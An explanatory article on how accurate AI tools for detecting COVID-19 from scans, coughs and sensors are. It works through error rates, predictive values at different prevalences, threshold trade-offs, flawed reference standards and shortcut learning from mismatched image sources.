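# Reliability of AI-based COVID-19 diagnosis and why false detections still need human review

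## What AI tools for detecting COVID-19 do and how their errors are counted

AI tools for detecting COVID-19 estimate whether a person has the disease from indirect evidence, such as a chest X-ray or CT scan, a recorded cough, a list of symptoms, heart rates from a smartwatch, or routine measurements taken on admission to hospital. Researchers began building them in early 2020 and soon published hundreds. Many performed well on data similar to their training data but much worse on new patients. Their errors are either false detections (false positives), which are positive results for people who do not have COVID-19, or missed cases (false negatives), which are negative results for people who do. A false detection can send an uninfected patient to a COVID-19 ward while the real illness goes untreated, and a missed case can leave an infectious patient in a shared waiting room.

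Hospitals can catch such errors in several ways, none of which replaces the others. In human review, a clinician examines the case and can overrule the AI result before anyone acts on it. A laboratory can test a swab for the virus. The hospital can also try the tool on its own patients before relying on it.

### How laboratories confirm an infection

COVID-19 is usually confirmed by RT-PCR (reverse transcription polymerase chain reaction), a test that detects the genetic material of SARS-CoV-2, the coronavirus that causes the disease. *How is the COVID-19 virus detected using real time RT–PCR?* (Jawerth, 2020) describes the steps. A health worker swabs the nose or throat. Laboratory staff treat the sample with chemicals that remove proteins and fats and leave only RNA, the molecule that carries the virus's genes. This includes the patient's own RNA and any viral RNA. An enzyme transcribes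 the RNA into DNA, because the later steps can copy only DNA. Short DNA fragments then attach to any viral stretches, and a machine heats and cools the mixture through about 35 cycles. Each cycle doubles the number of copies, so a single viral strand becomes roughly 35 billion. The new copies release a fluorescent dye, and the sample counts as positive once the fluorescence passes a certain level.

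According to Jawerth, the laboratory work takes at least three hours and six to eight on average. Patients usually wait longer because of the time swabs spend in transport and in the queue for processing. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Overview of Testing for SARS-CoV-2* says most results take one to three days and a test costs about $75 to $100. Rapid antigen tests, which detect proteins of the virus, cost $5 to $50 and take 15 to 30 minutes, but they miss more infections. *How accurate are rapid antigen tests for diagnosing COVID-19?*, a November 2025 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, pooled 146 studies of people without symptoms. On average, the tests detected 55% of infections and correctly gave negative results for 99.5% of uninfected people. *Rapid antigen-based and rapid molecular tests for the detection of SARS-CoV-2*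 reports corresponding figures of 75% and 99% in a broader mix of people. US guidance therefore advises repeating a negative antigen test, up to three times, at intervals of 48 hours.

Researchers can only count an AI tool's errors against a reference standard, the test or judgement they take as the truth. For COVID-19 this is often RT-PCR, which also makes mistakes. *A Literature Review on the Use of Artificial Intelligence for the Diagnosis* (Mulrenan, Rhode and Fischer, 2022) cites figures showing that RT-PCR misses every infection on day 1, 67% on day 4 and 38% when symptoms begin. If a patient is swabbed too early for RT-PCR to detect the infection, and an AI tool rightly flags that patient from a scan, the study will record a false detection. RT-PCR can also err the other way, as the CDC warns that viral RNA can stay in the body for up to 90 days after a positive test. *The sensitivity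 and specificity of chest CT in the diagnosis of COVID-19* (Kovács, Palásti and colleagues, 2020) illustrated the problem by reversing the usual comparison, treating CT as a hypothetical gold standard and measuring RT-PCR against it.

### Why researchers turned to scans, coughs and sensors

Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and laboratories in several countries had RT-PCR tests by the end of the month. But swabs and chemical reagents ran short, and private laboratories in the United States built up backlogs of hundreds of thousands of tests. Doctors had to decide where to put patients with fevers well before their results came back.

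Most hospitals already had X-ray machines, which are quick and often portable. CT shows more, but it costs more and exposes the patient to more radiation. *Comparison of Lung Ultrasound versus Chest X-ray for Detection of Pulmonary Infiltrates* also notes that many places have few CT scanners and that staff must disinfect the equipment, which makes it hard to scan every suspected case. Trained radiologists were scarce too, which led to interest in automated reading. Tools based on coughs, symptom questionnaires and wearable sensors appealed because people could use them daily on phones and watches they already owned, without a swab or a clinic visit.

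Born, Beymer and colleagues (2021), in *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19*, found 463 relevant papers from 2020 on lung imaging alone. Half of the AI papers used X-rays, whereas 84% of the clinical papers on lung imaging of COVID-19 concerned CT. Almost 70% of the AI work used public image collections, which typically covered no more than a few hundred patients and included little detail about them. AI researchers seem to have been guided more by what data they could easily get than by what clinicians wanted to know.

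### From a scan to a reported result

An AI tool for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays receives each image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. The grid goes into a classifier, which in many imaging tools is a convolutional neural network. This kind of network consists of layers of simple calculations, each working on the output of the layer before. Mulrenan and colleagues explain that the lower layers may pick out edges and lines and the higher ones more specialised features. The network learns these features from images that developers supply with labels such as "COVID-19", "other pneumonia" and "normal". A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

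The labels used in training strongly affect what a network learns to detect. Of the 23 studies that Mulrenan and colleagues reviewed, 15 took their labels from a radiologist's annotation of the image, two from RT-PCR results and six from a mixture. A network trained on radiologists' labels learns to reproduce their readings of images, which is not quite the same as identifying people who carry the virus.

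For the patient in the emergency department, the network produces a score between 0 and 1, say 0.71. This can safely be read as a 71% chance of COVID-19 only if someone has checked the tool's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often patients with those scores have the disease. In the last step, the tool reports a positive if the score is above a set threshold. The same X-ray with a score of 0.71 would be reported as "COVID-19 suspected" at a threshold of 0.5 but as negative at 0.8. Tools that analyze coughs or smartwatch data follow the same steps with different input data.

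The harm an error does depends on how the tool is used. In screening, the tool checks people who feel well, such as staff at the start of a shift. Almost all of them are uninfected, so even a low rate of false detections produces many. Mulrenan and colleagues consider it impractical to image the general population, and cough and watch tools appeal mainly for screening. When a hospital uses a tool to sort patients on arrival, the result decides where they wait until the viral test comes back, and a mistake may last only that long. A tool that supports a doctor's diagnosis adds evidence, for instance when the doctor suspects that a negative RT-PCR is wrong. Born and colleagues describe a CT system that improved radiologists' performance in this role. When a tool diagnoses alone, nobody checks the result, so its errors reach the patient.

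A tool's success at one of these jobs is weak evidence that it will do another well. Yet 72% of the papers that Born and colleagues examined were about diagnosis. Al-Momani (2024), however, points out in *A Literature Review on the Relative Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest CT Scans* that no professional medical body recommends chest CT for detecting COVID-19 early.

### Counting the errors

Imagine that a hospital runs a tool on 100 patients, 20 of whom have COVID-19 according to the reference standard.

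| | Tool reports positive | Tool reports negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 17 | 3 (missed cases) | 20 |
| Not infected | 8 (false detections) | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of infected people the tool flags, here 17 of 20, or 85%. Specificity is the share of uninfected people it clears, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Both are more informative than the overall share of correct results, which is 89% for this tool, because a program that reported "negative" for everybody would still be correct 80% of the time without finding a single case. The chance that a positive result is correct is a separate figure, the positive predictive value. It is 17 of 25 in this table, and it falls as infection becomes rarer.

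Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A lower threshold might flag 19 of the 20 infected patients but clear only 56 of the 80 uninfected ones, for a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. A higher threshold might flag only 12 of the infected patients but clear 78 of the uninfected ones, for a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97.5%. As long as some uninfected patients score higher than some infected ones, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

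Researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on any one threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen infected person scores higher than a randomly chosen uninfected one. If 20 of 100 patients are infected, there are 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one infected and one uninfected patient. If the infected patient has the higher score in 1,472 of those pairs, the AUC is 0.92. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a tool that scores every infected patient above every uninfected one has an AUC of 1.

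A good AUC does not determine a system's error rates at the threshold in use. Two systems that Born and colleagues rated among the best both had an AUC of 0.92, but the CT system had a sensitivity of 84.3% and a specificity of 82.8%, while the X-ray system had a sensitivity of 88.0% and a specificity of 79.0%. Among the 80 uninfected patients in the table, the CT system would produce about 14 false detections and the X-ray system about 17.

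The source of the 100 patients also matters. Internal validation tests a tool on held-out data from the same source as the training data. A common version, k-fold cross-validation, divides the data into several parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out and repeats until every part has been used for testing. External validation uses data from a different source, as a hospital does when it adopts a tool developed elsewhere, and the figures tend to drop. One CT system in Born and colleagues' selection had an AUC of 0.95 internally and 0.88 externally. All 23 studies in the review by Mulrenan and colleagues did internal validation, but only seven also did external validation. The review's sensitivities of 79% to 100% and AUCs of 0.85 to 1.00 are impressive, but they mostly reflect performance on data from the same source as the training data.

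### Why COVID-19 is hard to recognise from its effects

RT-PCR detects genetic sequences unique to the virus, whereas AI tools must rely on the body's reaction, which is similar for many infections. *Comparison of Lung Ultrasound versus Chest X-ray for Detection of Pulmonary Infiltrates* reports that fever, cough, breathlessness, muscle pain and headache are indistinguishable from the symptoms of other respiratory infections. On scans, COVID-19 typically appears as ground-glass opacities (hazy patches) near the outer edge of the lungs and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) in several lobes, but other kinds of pneumonia can produce both.

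Chest imaging produces false positives even without AI. *Screening, Diagnostic and Prognostic Tests for COVID-19* reports a meta-analysis of 34 studies with 9,339 patients in which CT correctly identified 89.9% of those with COVID-19 but wrongly flagged 38% of those without it as having it. For X-rays, the false-positive rate ranged from 11% to 89% across studies. Cochrane concluded in *Thoracic imaging tests for the diagnosis of COVID-19* (2022) that chest CT and ultrasound are better at ruling out COVID-19 than at distinguishing it from other respiratory problems, though about half of the studies had a high or unclear risk of bias.

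A specificity figure means little unless one knows which patients without COVID-19 were included. Telling COVID-19 from healthy lungs is much easier than telling it from influenza or bacterial pneumonia, which is what an emergency department has to do in winter. Two of the 23 studies that Mulrenan and colleagues reviewed compared COVID-19 images only with normal ones.

Cases are also missed because some infected people show little or nothing to detect. Holzner, Pabst and colleagues (2021), in *SARS‐CoV‐2 rapid antigen test*, tested 2,375 patients at the emergency department of a German university hospital, whether or not they had symptoms. RT-PCR was positive in 551, and 35.2% of those had no symptoms. A symptom questionnaire could not have found them. CT would have missed many as well, since Cochrane found its sensitivity poor in people without symptoms. Timing also affects CT results. In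 the studies where CT picked up lung changes in 97–98% of patients, the patients were more than six days into their symptoms.

Some evidence suggests that AI can detect COVID-19 cases that a visual reading of a CT scan misses. Born and colleagues report that a system based on CT scans and clinical information identified 68% of RT-PCR-positive patients whose scans looked normal, though it still missed about a third of them.

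### Where the field stands in 2026

The most recent overview, *Artificial Intelligence for COVID-19 Diagnosis* (Caliman-Sturdza, September 2026), concludes that early studies had high internal accuracy, but most had bias, little external validation and poor real-world applicability. It is a narrative review, meaning an expert's survey of a field, and does not measure how common each fault is. Systematic counts support its conclusion. Born and colleagues gave only 12 of the 463 papers they reviewed a high rating for maturity, and a 2021 review of 62 studies by Roberts and colleagues found no model of potential clinical use.

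Techniques have advanced since then. Caliman-Sturdza covers transformer models (a newer kind of neural network) and tools that combine images with clinical data, but still lists familiar difficulties: new patients who differ from those in the training data, fairness between groups of patients, and confounders, which are factors linked to both the input and the diagnosis that can make a tool look accurate for the wrong reason. Reporting standards and regulation have improved. For further work, Caliman-Sturdza prioritizes external validation, integration into clinical practice, and evidence of how the tools affect patients and hospital operations.

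Some tools did reach patients, including one CT system in Born and colleagues' selection that was running in 16 hospitals within four weeks. But deployment shows only that a hospital could install the software, and there is little evidence that medical AI in general benefits patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions for three of them.

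## Why a positive result is often false when few people are infected

How far a doctor can trust a positive result depends partly on how common the infection is among the people tested. The same tool, at the same threshold, can be correct in 90% of its positive results on a ward with many COVID-19 patients but in only 10% in a screening programme where few people are infected. Sensitivity is measured only in infected people and specificity only in uninfected people, so neither figure reflects how common the infection is.

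### Predictive values in one emergency department

In *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Chest X-ray*, Ippolito, Maino and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network on X-rays from the emergency department of a hospital in Monza, Italy. Its results in distinguishing COVID-19 from healthy lungs were as follows.

| | AI positive | AI negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 1,419 | 79 (missed cases) | 1,498 |
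| Not infected | 127 (false detections) | 515 | 642 |
| Total | 1,546 | 594 | 2,140 |

The rows give a sensitivity of 94.7% (1,419 of 1,498) and a specificity of 80.2% (515 of 642). But a doctor with a positive result doesn't yet know whether the patient is infected, and so needs the first column. It gives the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are correct, which is 1,419 of 1,546, or about 92%. The negative predictive value (NPV), the share of negative results that are correct, is 515 of 594, or about 87%.

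Each column mixes infected and uninfected people, so both predictive values depend on the mix. In this table, 70% of the patients were infected because of how the researchers chose the images. They sampled the infected patients' X-rays from April to September 2020 and took the healthy ones from people who had come in before the pandemic with complaints such as trauma or chest pain. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. Its methods section gives 1,140 infected and 1,000 healthy X-rays, which does not match the table, and the counts for the radiologist who read the same images add up to 1,510 and 630. The table is adequate for showing the arithmetic, but 92% is not an estimate of how often a positive result would have been right in Monza's daily practice.

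To work out the predictive values for a different mix, take the prevalence, which is the share of the people tested who are infected. Multiplying it by the sensitivity gives the share of all those tested who are infected and flagged. The share who are uninfected and flagged is (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity). The PPV is the first of these divided by the sum of the two, and similar reasoning gives the NPV:

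PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

NPV = (specificity × (1 − prevalence)) ÷ [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

### The same error rates among 10,000 people

Suppose a health authority uses the Monza tool to screen 10,000 people, 2% of whom are infected. The tool flags 189 of the 200 infected people and misses 11. It clears 7,860 of the 9,800 uninfected people and flags the other 1,940. Of the 2,129 positive results, 189 are correct, a PPV of about 9%. The table compares this with two other levels of prevalence, keeping sensitivity and specificity fixed.

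| Prevalence | True detections | Missed cases | False detections | Correct negatives | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6,629 | 371 | 594 | 2,406 | 92% | 87% |
| 10% | 947 | 53 | 1,782 | 7,218 | 35% | 99.3% |
| 2% | 189 | 11 | 1,940 | 7,860 | 9% | 99.9% |

At these error rates, most positive results are wrong when prevalence is below about 17%. The NPV rises as prevalence falls, but the 99.9% in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because 98% of these people were uninfected to begin with.

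A positive result still carries information at 2% prevalence. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, describe the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). For the Monza tool it is about 4.8, and a positive result multiplies the odds of infection by that number whatever the prevalence. At 2% the odds start at 1 to 49 and rise to roughly 1 to 10. At 70% they start at 7 to 3 and rise to about 11 to 1. Swabbing only the people flagged in the screening programme would take about 11 viral tests to find each case, compared with 50 for swabbing everyone.

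People easily mistake a test's sensitivity for its PPV. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer that is positive in about 86% of men who have the disease. That figure applies only to men already known to have cancer, but many people would take it to mean that a man with a positive result almost certainly has it.

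When infection is rare, improving specificity raises the PPV far more than improving sensitivity. If the Monza tool found all 200 infected people, its PPV would rise only from 8.9% to 9.3%. If it kept its present sensitivity and reached a specificity of 98%, false detections would fall from 1,940 to 196 and the PPV would be 49%. *COVID antigen tests carry false positive risk* (Oakes, 2020) reports a US Food and Drug Administration warning to laboratories about rapid antigen tests, which gives the example of a test with 98% specificity that had a PPV of 80% at 10% prevalence but 30% at 1%. Screening the same people every day produces more false alarms, because each test of an uninfected person is another chance of a false positive.

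Albiol, Albiol and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of Covid-19 early detection between convolutional neural networks and radiologists*, tested a combination of four neural networks on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. They caution that the rate of false positives could be "up to 30%", especially where COVID-19 is uncommon. The figure comes from a specificity of 70%, so it means that the tool flags up to 30% of uninfected people. Readers could easily mistake it for the share of positive results that are wrong, which is much higher when few people are infected. At that threshold, the tool's sensitivity is 85%, so screening 10,000 people at 2% prevalence would yield 170 true detections and 2,940 false ones, meaning that nearly 95% of the positive results would be wrong.

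### Why sensitivity and specificity change too

A tool's error rates usually change in a new population, although the 10,000-person calculation assumes they stay the same. Usher-Smith and colleagues call this the spectrum effect and trace it to most diseases coming in degrees. A test is most likely to err on people near the borderline, and populations differ in how many such people they contain. Infected people in a hospital tend to be sicker than those found by screening, which makes them easier to detect. The hospital's uninfected patients are often ill with something similar, so they are more likely to get a false positive.

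Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, looked for this pattern in 6,909 studies of medical tests of all kinds, comparing studies of the same test with one another. Compared with the quarter of studies with the lowest prevalence, the quarter with the highest had 1.47 times the odds of detecting a true case and 0.47 times the odds of clearing an unaffected person. *Diagnostic performance of standardized typical CT findings for COVID-19* also found that sensitivity tended to rise with prevalence.

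On this evidence, the estimate of 1,940 false detections may be too high and the estimate of 11 missed cases too low. As a rough illustration, applying the ratios from Murad and colleagues to the Monza tool would give it a specificity of about 90% and a sensitivity of about 92% in the low-prevalence group. At 2% prevalence, the PPV would then rise from 9% to about 15%, but most positives would still be false.

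Prevalence may be only a proxy for how ill people are. In *Accuracy of deep learning-based computed tomography diagnostic system for COVID-19*, Ikenoue, Kataoka and colleagues (2021) tested a CT tool called Ali-M3 on patients at 11 Japanese hospitals. Among 617 patients with symptoms, 47% of whom were infected, it had a sensitivity of 80.6% and a specificity of 68.3%. Among 86 patients without symptoms, prevalence was similar, at 43%, but sensitivity fell to 51.4% and specificity to 59.2%, only slightly better than chance. Sensitivity also rose with time since symptoms began, from around 70% in the first days to nearly 100% after ten days.

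How researchers recruit people can have the same effect. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a rule that uses no AI and counts anyone with symptoms as positive. Most of the study's volunteers came through a British testing service that people used because they felt ill, so nearly all the infected volunteers had symptoms. Among the volunteers, the rule had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 73%. In an illustrative general population with 2% prevalence, where a third of infected people have no symptoms, its sensitivity was 65% and its specificity 80%. Someone who relied on the volunteers' results would expect the rule to miss 8 of 200 infected people in that population, but it would miss 70.

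Putting the local prevalence into the PPV formula therefore corrects only part of the error. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection, which the doctor expects 10% of patients to have. One study compared patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic and reported 97% for both sensitivity and specificity, which would give a PPV of 78%. A second study tested a general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which would give a PPV of 50%. The Monza comparison resembles the first study because it compared people with COVID-19 to people with healthy lungs. Its specificity could be lower among patients with other chest infections.

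### What each threshold costs

A hospital can reduce false detections by raising the threshold for a positive result, but the tool will then miss more cases. Albiol and colleagues report their tool's sensitivity at several levels of specificity. The table applies three of these pairs of sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 people, 2% of whom are infected.

| Specificity | Sensitivity | True detections | Missed cases | False detections | PPV |
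|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 31% | 62 | 138 | 196 | 24% |
| 86% | 66% | 132 | 68 | 1,372 | 9% |
| 70% | 85% | 170 | 30 | 2,940 | 5% |

The strictest setting misses more than two-thirds of the infected people, yet three in four of its positives are still false. For their main results, Albiol and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, a common convention known as maximizing the Youden index. At 2% prevalence, one percentage point of specificity affects 98 people in 10,000, while one point of sensitivity affects only two. Weighting the two points equally therefore treats a missed case as 49 times as bad as a false detection. That may be right for a nursing home but wrong for a school, so somebody should choose the weighting deliberately.

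Lowering a test's threshold to find more infected patients adds fewer false detections per extra case where infection is common. In the Japanese hospitals, lowering Ali-M3's threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 would find about 25 more of the 289 infected patients and add about 82 false detections, or roughly three for each extra case. If the error rates carried over to a population with 2% prevalence, the same change would add about 140 false detections per extra case. For this reason, *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, a paper on tuberculosis, recommends fitting testing policies to each setting.

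Ikenoue and colleagues favour the lower threshold for sorting patients on arrival because a missed case can start an outbreak on a ward, whereas a false detection uses up protective equipment and isolation space. They conclude that the tool could help rule out COVID-19. But in their data, at a threshold of 0.2, about 31 of the 173 patients with negative results (18%) were infected according to the viral test, a rate few hospitals would want in shared rooms.

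Outside the hospital, a false detection can cost people work or schooling, while a missed case may encourage an infected person to mix with others. Coppock and colleagues, whose audio tools did no better than a list of symptoms, offer a way to put such costs on one scale. They assign a value, or utility, to each of the four possible outcomes and calculate the average value per test, which they call the expected utility (EU):

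EU = prevalence × [(u₁₁ − u₀₁) × sensitivity + u₀₁] + (1 − prevalence) × [(u₀₀ − u₁₀) × specificity + u₁₀]

The first subscript is the tool's result and the second is the truth, with 1 for infected and 0 for uninfected, so u₁₀ is the value of a false detection. Coppock and colleagues measure everything in infections prevented. In one of their illustrative settings, an infected person would pass the virus to one other person on average, and isolation prevents this. Isolating anyone, infected or not, does as much harm as 0.2 infections. A missed case leads to 0.25 extra infections because the person becomes less careful. A true detection is then worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, a false detection −0.2, a missed case −0.25 and a correct negative 0. For the Monza tool at 2% prevalence:

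EU = 0.02 × [(0.8 + 0.25) × 0.947 − 0.25] + 0.98 × [(0 + 0.2) × 0.802 − 0.2]

EU = 0.0149 − 0.0388 = −0.0239

At 2% prevalence, 10,000 tests do a net harm equivalent to about 239 infections, so it would be better not to test at all. At 10% prevalence, the same values give a net benefit of about 388 infections prevented. The result also depends on the harm of isolation, which is hard to measure. If isolating one person does as much harm as 0.02 infections instead of 0.2, the programme at 2% prevalence prevents the equivalent of about 144 infections. The break-even point at that prevalence is about 0.09, close to the positive predictive value (PPV), because the programme has to isolate about 11 people for each infected person it finds.

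The formula's result is only as reliable as the values put into it. The values used here assume that everyone who tests positive isolates and infects nobody, and they leave out harms specific to hospitals, such as an uninfected patient catching the virus on a COVID-19 ward. The formula is useful because people who disagree about a threshold can see which value they disagree about.

### When the viral test is wrong

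All of these counts depend on the reference standard being correct, but RT-PCR misses some infections. If 500 of 1,000 people are infected, and RT-PCR misses 20% of them but never gives a false positive, it labels 400 people infected and 600 uninfected. An AI tool that makes no mistakes would flag all 500 infected people, and a study would record 100 of them as false detections. The tool's measured specificity would be 83% (500 of 600) and its PPV 80%, even though every positive result was correct.

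A miss rate of 20% is realistic. *Reconstructing the COVID-19 incidence in India using airport screening data in Japan* uses estimates in which the sensitivity of RT-PCR peaks at 80.9%, three days after symptoms begin. *Insight into the practical performance of RT-PCR testing for SARS-CoV-2*, which used antibody tests and swabs from only 60 people, estimated that RT-PCR missed 34% of infections on the first day of symptoms and 11% four days later. Arevalo-Rodriguez, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2020) reviewed 34 studies in *False-negative results of initial RT-PCR assays for COVID-19*. The results varied so much that the miss rate in a new study could be anywhere from 2% to 54%, and they rated the certainty of this evidence as very low.

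When Ikenoue and colleagues adjusted their results for infections that RT-PCR had missed, their estimate of Ali-M3's specificity rose from 68.3% to 81.3%, while its sensitivity stayed at 80.6%. By that estimate, many of the tool's apparent false detections were real infections.

Errors in the reference standard can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. Suppose that RT-PCR misses 100 of the 500 infected people and the AI tool misses the same 100, perhaps because they are so early in the illness that there is little virus in the nose and no change in the lungs. If the two tests also agree on everyone else, the study reports 100% sensitivity and 100% specificity for a tool that misses one infection in five. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the direction of the bias depends on whether the two tests tend to err on the same patients. A study that compares only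 those two tests can't easily determine whether they do.

One remedy is to use more evidence about who was infected. Albiol and colleagues used antibody tests as well as RT-PCR, but accept that their negative group probably still included some infected patients. Another remedy is a statistical model that assumes no test is perfect and estimates all their error rates together. In *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests*, such a model raised the estimated sensitivity of a rapid antigen test from 65.3% to 82.7%. It also lowered the estimated number of infections, which implies that some positive RT-PCR results were wrong.

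Infections missed by RT-PCR, the reference standard, matter most where many people are infected. In the 10,000-person example, an RT-PCR test that misses a fifth of infections would miss 40 of the 200 infected people. Even if the X-ray tool flagged all 40, they would explain only about 2% of its apparent false detections.

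## How image models learn the source of a scan instead of the disease

A tool's error rates can carry over to new patients only if its scores depend on signs of the disease. Many of the models built in 2020 to read chest images instead relied heavily on traces of the hospital, website or archive an image came from. Such traces are shortcuts, meaning features that predict the label in the training data without being signs of the disease. The problem is older than COVID-19. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) mentions networks that classified skin lesions by pen marks in the photographs, and others that detected collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them.

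### How a shortcut forms

Developers needed X-rays of people with and without COVID-19. *Explainable Machine Learning for COVID-19 Pneumonia Classification With Texture-Based Features Extraction* reports that most public COVID-19 collections had no images of uninfected patients from the same hospitals, so developers took those from elsewhere. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reconstructed a typical combination. The 408 positive X-rays came from the GitHub-COVID repository, whose organisers had gathered them from figures in scientific papers and from websites. The 112,120 negative X-rays came from a single hospital run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

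Suppose the NIH hospital marks the left side of the body with a letter L in one style, while the images from papers have letters in other styles. Training brings the network's scores closer to the labels, so it strengthens the network's response to any feature that separates the two groups, whether a hazy patch in the lung or the shape of a letter. In these data the letter is the better guide, because some infected patients have clear lungs and some uninfected patients have hazy ones, while the style of the letter depends only on where the image came from. Once the network is using the letter to bring its scores close to the labels, little error remains, so further training does little to strengthen its response to the lungs.

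A network that relies on the letter also does well on the held-out images, because they come from the same two collections and have the same letters. Cross-validation only repeats the test with other images that have the same flaw. The network can reach a sensitivity and specificity close to 100% on these tests.

At a new hospital, staff mark X-rays in the same style whether or not the patient is infected. If that style resembles the one in the positive collection, the network will tend to flag uninfected patients along with infected ones. If it resembles the one in the negative collection, the network will tend to miss cases. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, because the marking no longer differs between infected and uninfected patients.

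In the extreme case, known as worst-case confounding, all the positive images come from one source and all the negative ones from another. This is very hard to correct afterwards. If each source had supplied some of both, developers could have compared infected and uninfected patients within a source, or used a training method that penalises the network for recognising the source. When the two groups come from entirely separate sources, the source labels match the diagnosis labels exactly, so penalising the network for recognising the source also penalises it for recognising the disease. DeGrave and colleagues note that developers had assembled training data for CT scans in the same way.

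A network can identify which collection an X-ray came from without using the lungs. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) describes a test in which Maguolo and Nanni removed the lung region from X-rays before training. Their models could still identify an image's collection, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.9997. The models also "diagnosed" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

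### Faults in the data and the errors they cause

Besides taking positives and negatives from different places, researchers merged collections without checking what was in them. Roberts and colleagues use the term "Frankenstein datasets" for collections assembled from others and released under a new name. One of these combined several collections, one of which already contained another, so some X-rays appeared twice. If one copy of an image is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a network can get the test image right by having memorised it. The same thing happens when different X-rays of one patient are split between the training and test data. Duplicates hide false detections and missed cases alike, because the test no longer measures performance on new patients. One paper reported external validation on a collection that included both of the collections used to train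 its model.

Developers often had no practical way to check their data for this bias. In *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias*, Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues (2021) identified more than a hundred public collections of COVID-19 X-rays. Only nine had enough documentation for anyone to assess their risk of bias, and published papers rarely used those nine. Most of the rest recombined images from other collections or came with no information about the patients.

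A model can also learn to recognise a patient's age instead of the disease. In 16 of the 61 papers that Roberts and colleagues examined, the researchers used a well-known pneumonia collection as controls, commonly without mentioning that all its patients were children aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were adults. A small child's chest X-ray looks different from an adult's for reasons unrelated to infection, and hospitals usually take it with a lower dose of radiation. Michael Roberts says in the University of Cambridge's *Novel Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2* that such a model was useful only for telling children from adults. On an adult ward, a model that associates adult chests with COVID-19 would produce false detections in patients with bacterial pneumonia, the condition it was supposed to learn from the controls. The original test would not reveal this if its pneumonia patients were children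 too.

Many public repositories also let anyone contribute a COVID-19 image, without assurance that a viral test confirmed the diagnosis. If some images labeled COVID-19 show another kind of pneumonia, a network trained on them learns to flag that pneumonia as COVID-19 too. These false detections count as correct when the test images have the same wrong labels.

Even when the diagnoses in a repository are correct, its patients may not be typical. Authors tend to publish unusual or severe cases, so a model trained on their figures may miss mild ones. Severe illness also changes how radiographers take the picture. They usually X-ray a standing patient from back to front, but a patient too ill to move from front to back. Roberts and colleagues warn that a model may associate severe disease with the direction of the X-ray instead of signs in the lungs. Such a model could flag a bedridden patient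 with heart failure and clear an infected patient who is well enough to stand. The original image files would help researchers check for this because they record how the hospital took the picture. But *Machine Learning for COVID-19 Diagnosis and Prognostication* (2021) points out that some popular collections consist of pictures from journal articles, without access to the original files.

The last fault is circular labelling, in which someone diagnoses patients from the same images that the model will receive. An infected patient whose lungs look clear is then labelled "negative". If the model also classifies the patient as negative, the study counts a missed case as a correct result. The study therefore fails to count the infections that are hardest to see.

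Labels in the large general collections, which supplied many of the negatives, have a related weakness because software assigned most of them by searching the text of radiologists' reports. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report on a lymphoma patient with a fever, in which the radiologist concluded that nothing suggested pneumonia. The software labelled the X-ray "pneumonia" because the word appeared in the report.

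### What the University of Washington study found

DeGrave and Janizek, then doctoral students in Su-In Lee's laboratory at the University of Washington, tested whether published COVID-19 models relied on shortcuts. The university's Allen School describes the study, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. The published papers mostly provided instructions for building a model rather than the trained model itself, so the team built a representative network and varied it, eventually auditing hundreds of models, as Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports.

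The researchers trained models on GitHub-COVID and NIH images. They then tested the models on held-out images from the same sources and on an external dataset from the Valencia region of Spain, which stood in for new hospitals. The models still performed well on the held-out images, but according to the Allen School, their accuracy fell by half on the external ones.

The researchers also trained models on the Spanish dataset and tested them on the first one. They expected better results, since the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region and were published by the same research team, but performance fell in the same way. The negatives came from one hospital before the pandemic and the positives from several hospitals during it, and these differences were apparently enough for the models to learn a shortcut.

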